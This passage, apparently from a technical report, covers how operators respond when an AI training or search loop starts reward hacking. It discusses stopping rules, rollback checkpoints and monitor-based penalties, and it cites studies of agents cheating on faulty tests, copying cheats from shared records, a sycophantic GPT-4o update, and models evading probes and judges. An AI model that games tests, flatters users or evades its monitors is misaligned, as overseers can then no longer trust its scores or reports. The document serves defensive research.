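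The operator can also pay for a gold measurement before deciding whether to stop. After an alarm in the first setting, stopping has an expected loss of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, so a conclusive measurement is worth buying if it costs less than the equivalent of 1.2 points. In the second setting, the expected loss from stopping is under 0.1 points, so a measurement would rarely be worth buying.

The base rate also changes during a run. The onset forecasts from Deng and colleagues estimate how many runs will be exploiting the metric by each step. If the imaginary detector raises an alarm at a step by which 5 percent of simulated runs have started exploiting the metric, the alarm has a 32 percent chance of being right. The chance is 90 percent at a step by which half of the runs have started.

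### Gains that come late

The gain forgone, G, is hard to estimate because nobody sees what a stopped loop would have done next. Searches that ran to the end of a fixed budget give some idea. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six research agents 100 steps to improve the code for each of 18 machine learning tasks, and repeated each search three times. All six agents used the same language model, GPT-5.4. The last column gives the average improvement on hidden test data, as a fraction of the range from the worst possible score to the best.

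| Agent | Share of gain from steps 51–100 | Average step of best validation score | Test improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 11% | 49 | 0.132 |
| AIDE | 12% | 79 | 0.178 |
| Autoresearch | 19% | 91 | 0.192 |
| OpenEvolve | 22% | 71 | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 30% | 74 | 0.193 |
| AIRA | 32% | 72 | 0.132 |

Stopping at step 50 would have saved half the budget and given up between a tenth and a third of the gain. The late gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the agents' progress could be measured only on validation data until the hidden test at the end. Validation and test improvement differed by 0.02 to 0.04 on average, which is not negligible next to the improvements in the table.

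A slow start is a poor reason to stop a run. AI Scientist v2 took 16 steps on average to beat the starting code, longer than any other agent, yet it finished first by a narrow margin. Across all the runs, the share of improvement that came late was not significantly related to the final result.

Zou and colleagues also tried changing the search when it stalled. Their agent begins like Autoresearch, Karpathy's program, which keeps a change only if the validation score rises. After a set number of steps without progress, the agent opens several branches from the best candidates so far and develops them in turn. Its average test improvement was 0.208, compared with 0.192 for Autoresearch. The difference is small, and Zou and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, but it takes little effort to try this before giving up on a loop that has merely stalled.

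Some searches also get worse before they get better. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent rewrites its own program, and the search keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 20 to 50 percent. Two versions in the final agent's lineage, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but the lineage later produced an agent better than all its predecessors. A rule that discarded any version worse than its parent would have ended that lineage at round 4.

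These dips come from a single run, and some may be noise. The search tested most versions on 60 tasks or fewer, and a success rate of 40 percent on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. But a related finding suggests the same thing. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) cites an earlier system, HGM, whose designers found that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicts the value of its descendants, so they scored each agent together with its descendants.

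The dips were also in the score the search was optimizing, whereas exploitation raises that score. An operator can tolerate such dips for a while and still act quickly when the proxy score rises but the gold score does not.

### Continuing the search while holding back the release

An operator can let a search continue and release only the best version that has passed an independent check. An alarm then blocks a release instead of ending the search, which keeps a real exploit from reaching anyone and means a false alarm only causes a delay. This sacrifices much less than a cautious stopping rule such as the angle-based one from Karwowski and colleagues, which gave up real improvement to avoid any decline.

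AIRA2 works roughly this way, and its leaderboard position rose from 71.8 to 76.0 between 24 and 72 hours. The extra 48 hours used 384 GPU-hours per competition on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. With a newer language model, the same extra computing raised the position only from 81.5 to 83.1. With the original model and half as many GPUs, AIRA2 did about as well, rising from 71.2 to 76.5. The standard errors are around 3.5 points, so the gain from each extra day is uncertain.

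Hambardzumyan and colleagues also gave up some training data, because they reserved a fifth of the labeled examples for scoring and selection and never retrained the chosen solution on them. Retraining might have improved it, but they would then have submitted a model that nobody had checked.

Continuing is harmful if the exploit takes over the search. When Codex's table of stored answers displaced its working C compiler, any later effort to improve the table was wasted. The operator has to remove the exploiting version from the pool, or at least keep a separate line of development that doesn't descend from it. For a loop that retrains a model, keeping a separate line means running a second copy from an earlier checkpoint, which doubles the computation.

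### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The release check has to be independent of the score that guided training, as a failed update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, illustrates. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

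OpenAI had combined several changes in training that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It launched the update because of the favorable results, and later called that the wrong decision.

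The favorable results were weaker evidence than they appeared, because the trial with users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and training had just started to reward those same ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the trial and the training reward. The testers' unease was vague, but it didn't depend on those ratings. The only harm in holding the update back for further tests would have been a delay, so G was small and a modest suspicion would have justified waiting.

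One case can't show how often testers' doubts are right, and cases where they were wrong rarely become public. OpenAI still changed its process so that problems with a model's behavior can block a release even when the numerical results look good.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, which reduced much of the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the full rollback took about 24 hours.

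### Choosing the version to restore

OpenAI could return to its previous release, but an operator in the middle of a training run has to choose among many checkpoints and often knows only a range of steps in which exploitation may have begun. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, that range spanned 142 steps.

The choice follows the same logic as the decision to stop. Let F(t) be the probability that exploitation had begun by step t. Restoring a checkpoint one step later preserves a useful step, worth g, with probability 1 − F(t). With probability F(t), it preserves a step of exploitation, which costs l. The best step to restore is therefore the one where:

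F(t) = g ÷ (g + l)

If a step of exploitation does four times as much harm as a useful step does good, the operator should go back to the step where there is a 20 percent chance that exploitation had already begun. If exploitation is equally likely to have begun at any step from 300 to 440, that is step 328. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, the operator would restore step 300.

Deng and colleagues define onset as the point when half the responses exploit the reward. A model restored from just before then could still exploit the reward in 40 percent of its responses, so even the early end of their predicted range is not a safe rollback point. An operator who uses such a forecast for rollback needs a much stricter definition of onset.

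After the alarm, the operator knows what to look for and can test saved checkpoints to narrow down when the exploit began. If the exploit only becomes more common over time, a binary search finds the first affected checkpoint among 40 in about six tests. Sampling 300 responses per test gives a 95 percent chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 1 percent of responses.

A model with a clean result may still have learned the exploit. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, models that rarely cheated at first later discovered a loophole and used it more and more. A restored model may do the same unless the operator has corrected the score.

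### Scores, records and data that preserve an exploit

After correcting the score, the operator also has to rescore everything in the loop's archive. If the archive kept the visible score of Codex's table of answers, for example, a keep-if-better rule would reject every genuine compiler until one passed more than 97 percent of the visible tests. But the operator should not reset the error budget of a statistical acceptance rule.

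The next agent that reads the archive can also learn the exploit from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with programming agents in November. Each problem had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at particular test cases, and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Many agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, much as agents in a search read earlier candidates.

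In one experiment, an AI reviewer examined 172 cheating submissions and approved only one. Each submission and its verdict then appeared in the record shown to another agent, and 59 of those 172 agents (34 percent) cheated too. The table compares this rate with those from other experiments that used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
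| A cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by the reviewer | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying an audit had reversed the decision and penalized its author | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

The experiments also differed in other ways, so comparisons between their rows are approximate. The last two rows come from the same experiment, where the added line reduced cheating but most agents still cheated. One likely reason is that the record shows them a way to pass the faulty test, which every honest program fails.

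If a rollback restores an earlier program but leaves the shared record in place, the exploit could therefore return within a round. The obvious remedy is to delete the cheat from the record. Vaid did not test this, but the low rate with an empty record suggests it might work. The operator can keep a copy of the cheat where the agents can't read it, for testing detectors.

The instructions may need changing too. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated without having seen any example of cheating. The agents in the 6 percent row were not told this.

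Cheating also carried over from one problem to the next within a conversation. Among agents that had solved a first problem with an accepted cheat in view, 70 percent cheated on a new problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 percent. Starting a new conversation after a rollback should therefore remove most of this effect, even if some notes survive.

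Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. When an honest teammate sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record carried no verdicts, but 82 percent did if it marked the cheat as accepted. In another experiment without verdicts, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater and no warning. That number fell to 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings. An honest agent's note in the record made almost no difference.

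How far this applies depends on the model. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all of them used programming problems with one faulty test. The rates may therefore be quite different where an honest solution can also earn a high score.

When a loop retrains its model, the exploit can survive in the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favored metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its goblin mentions, and the habit spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

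Mentions of the creatures fell after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the personality. That model's fine-tuning data contained many examples with the creatures, and OpenAI says that reusing a model's outputs as training data can reinforce such a habit. The data may not be the only reason the habit returned, because OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the original cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. An operator rolling back a model should likewise check any data that its later versions produced.

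### Changing the training run after an alarm

Some operators respond to an alarm by continuing the run but changing how training treats the flagged outputs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, describes setting the reward to zero for every attempt that a grading agent confirmed as reward hacking. Auditors also read the logs periodically and fixed tasks that had loopholes. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent throughout training, though this excludes any the grader missed.

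Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda compared several responses to a monitor's alarms, with ten runs of each, in their November study *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Qwen3-4B solved programming problems and could cheat by supplying its own test function. The monitor was either a language model judge or a probe, a small network that reads Qwen's activations. The obvious response, subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the monitor raised an alarm, failed in most runs.

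The rewards explain how accurate a monitor has to be. A program earned 0.5 points for being valid code and 3 more for passing, and an alarm cost 3. If the monitor is right about a fraction a of both honest and cheating programs, and honest attempts succeed a fraction s of the time, the average rewards are:

cheating = 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt = 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

Honesty brings more reward than cheating when the monitor's accuracy, a, is above 1 − s/2, where s is the success rate. At the 35 percent success rate typical of the point where cheating rose sharply, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5 percent of the time. Simulated monitors with 90 percent accuracy continued to work well, but real ones lost accuracy as the model learned to evade them.

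Lowering the alarm threshold suppressed cheating better, with the monitor catching more cheats but also raising more false alarms. Larger penalties also suppressed cheating better, while small ones did not reduce it at all. However, when the penalty was twice the reward for a correct answer and rose with the monitor's score, 40 percent of runs ended up returning almost only wrong answers.

Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalizing them, stopped the model from altering its activations to evade the probe. Some runs still learned cheats that the probe had missed from the beginning. Dropping answers brought no benefit with a language model judge.

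Stronger judges lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. The model's tricks also worked on judges it hadn't trained against. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43 percent for the judge used in training and by 30 to 34 percent for three others. An operator who uses a fresh judge to confirm that cheating has stopped may therefore get an overly favorable result.

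Honest work earned reward more often on easier problems. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest problems ended in cheating, compared with 60 percent of runs on the easiest, where cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on easy problems changed the results little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some cheating rather than just delaying it.

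Wong and colleagues then combined a lower threshold, easier problems and a stronger judge in two other settings. In a medical chat task, where the exploit was agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the exploitation rate fell by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, where the model invented facts to make the text seem more detailed, the rate fell by 86 points. A probe with similar changes did nearly as well on the medical task but lowered the rate on the biography task by only 9 points. All these results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers.

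In another test, which resembles a rollback, the researchers trained a probe on cheating programs from three completed runs, then repeated those runs from the start with the same random seeds and the probe in place. None of the repeated runs turned to cheating. The probe also suppressed cheating in runs with new seeds, but in those runs the model began shifting its activations to evade it. Developers can therefore use examples from a discarded run to train a monitor for the next attempt, though repeating whole runs is probably too expensive for most large-scale training.
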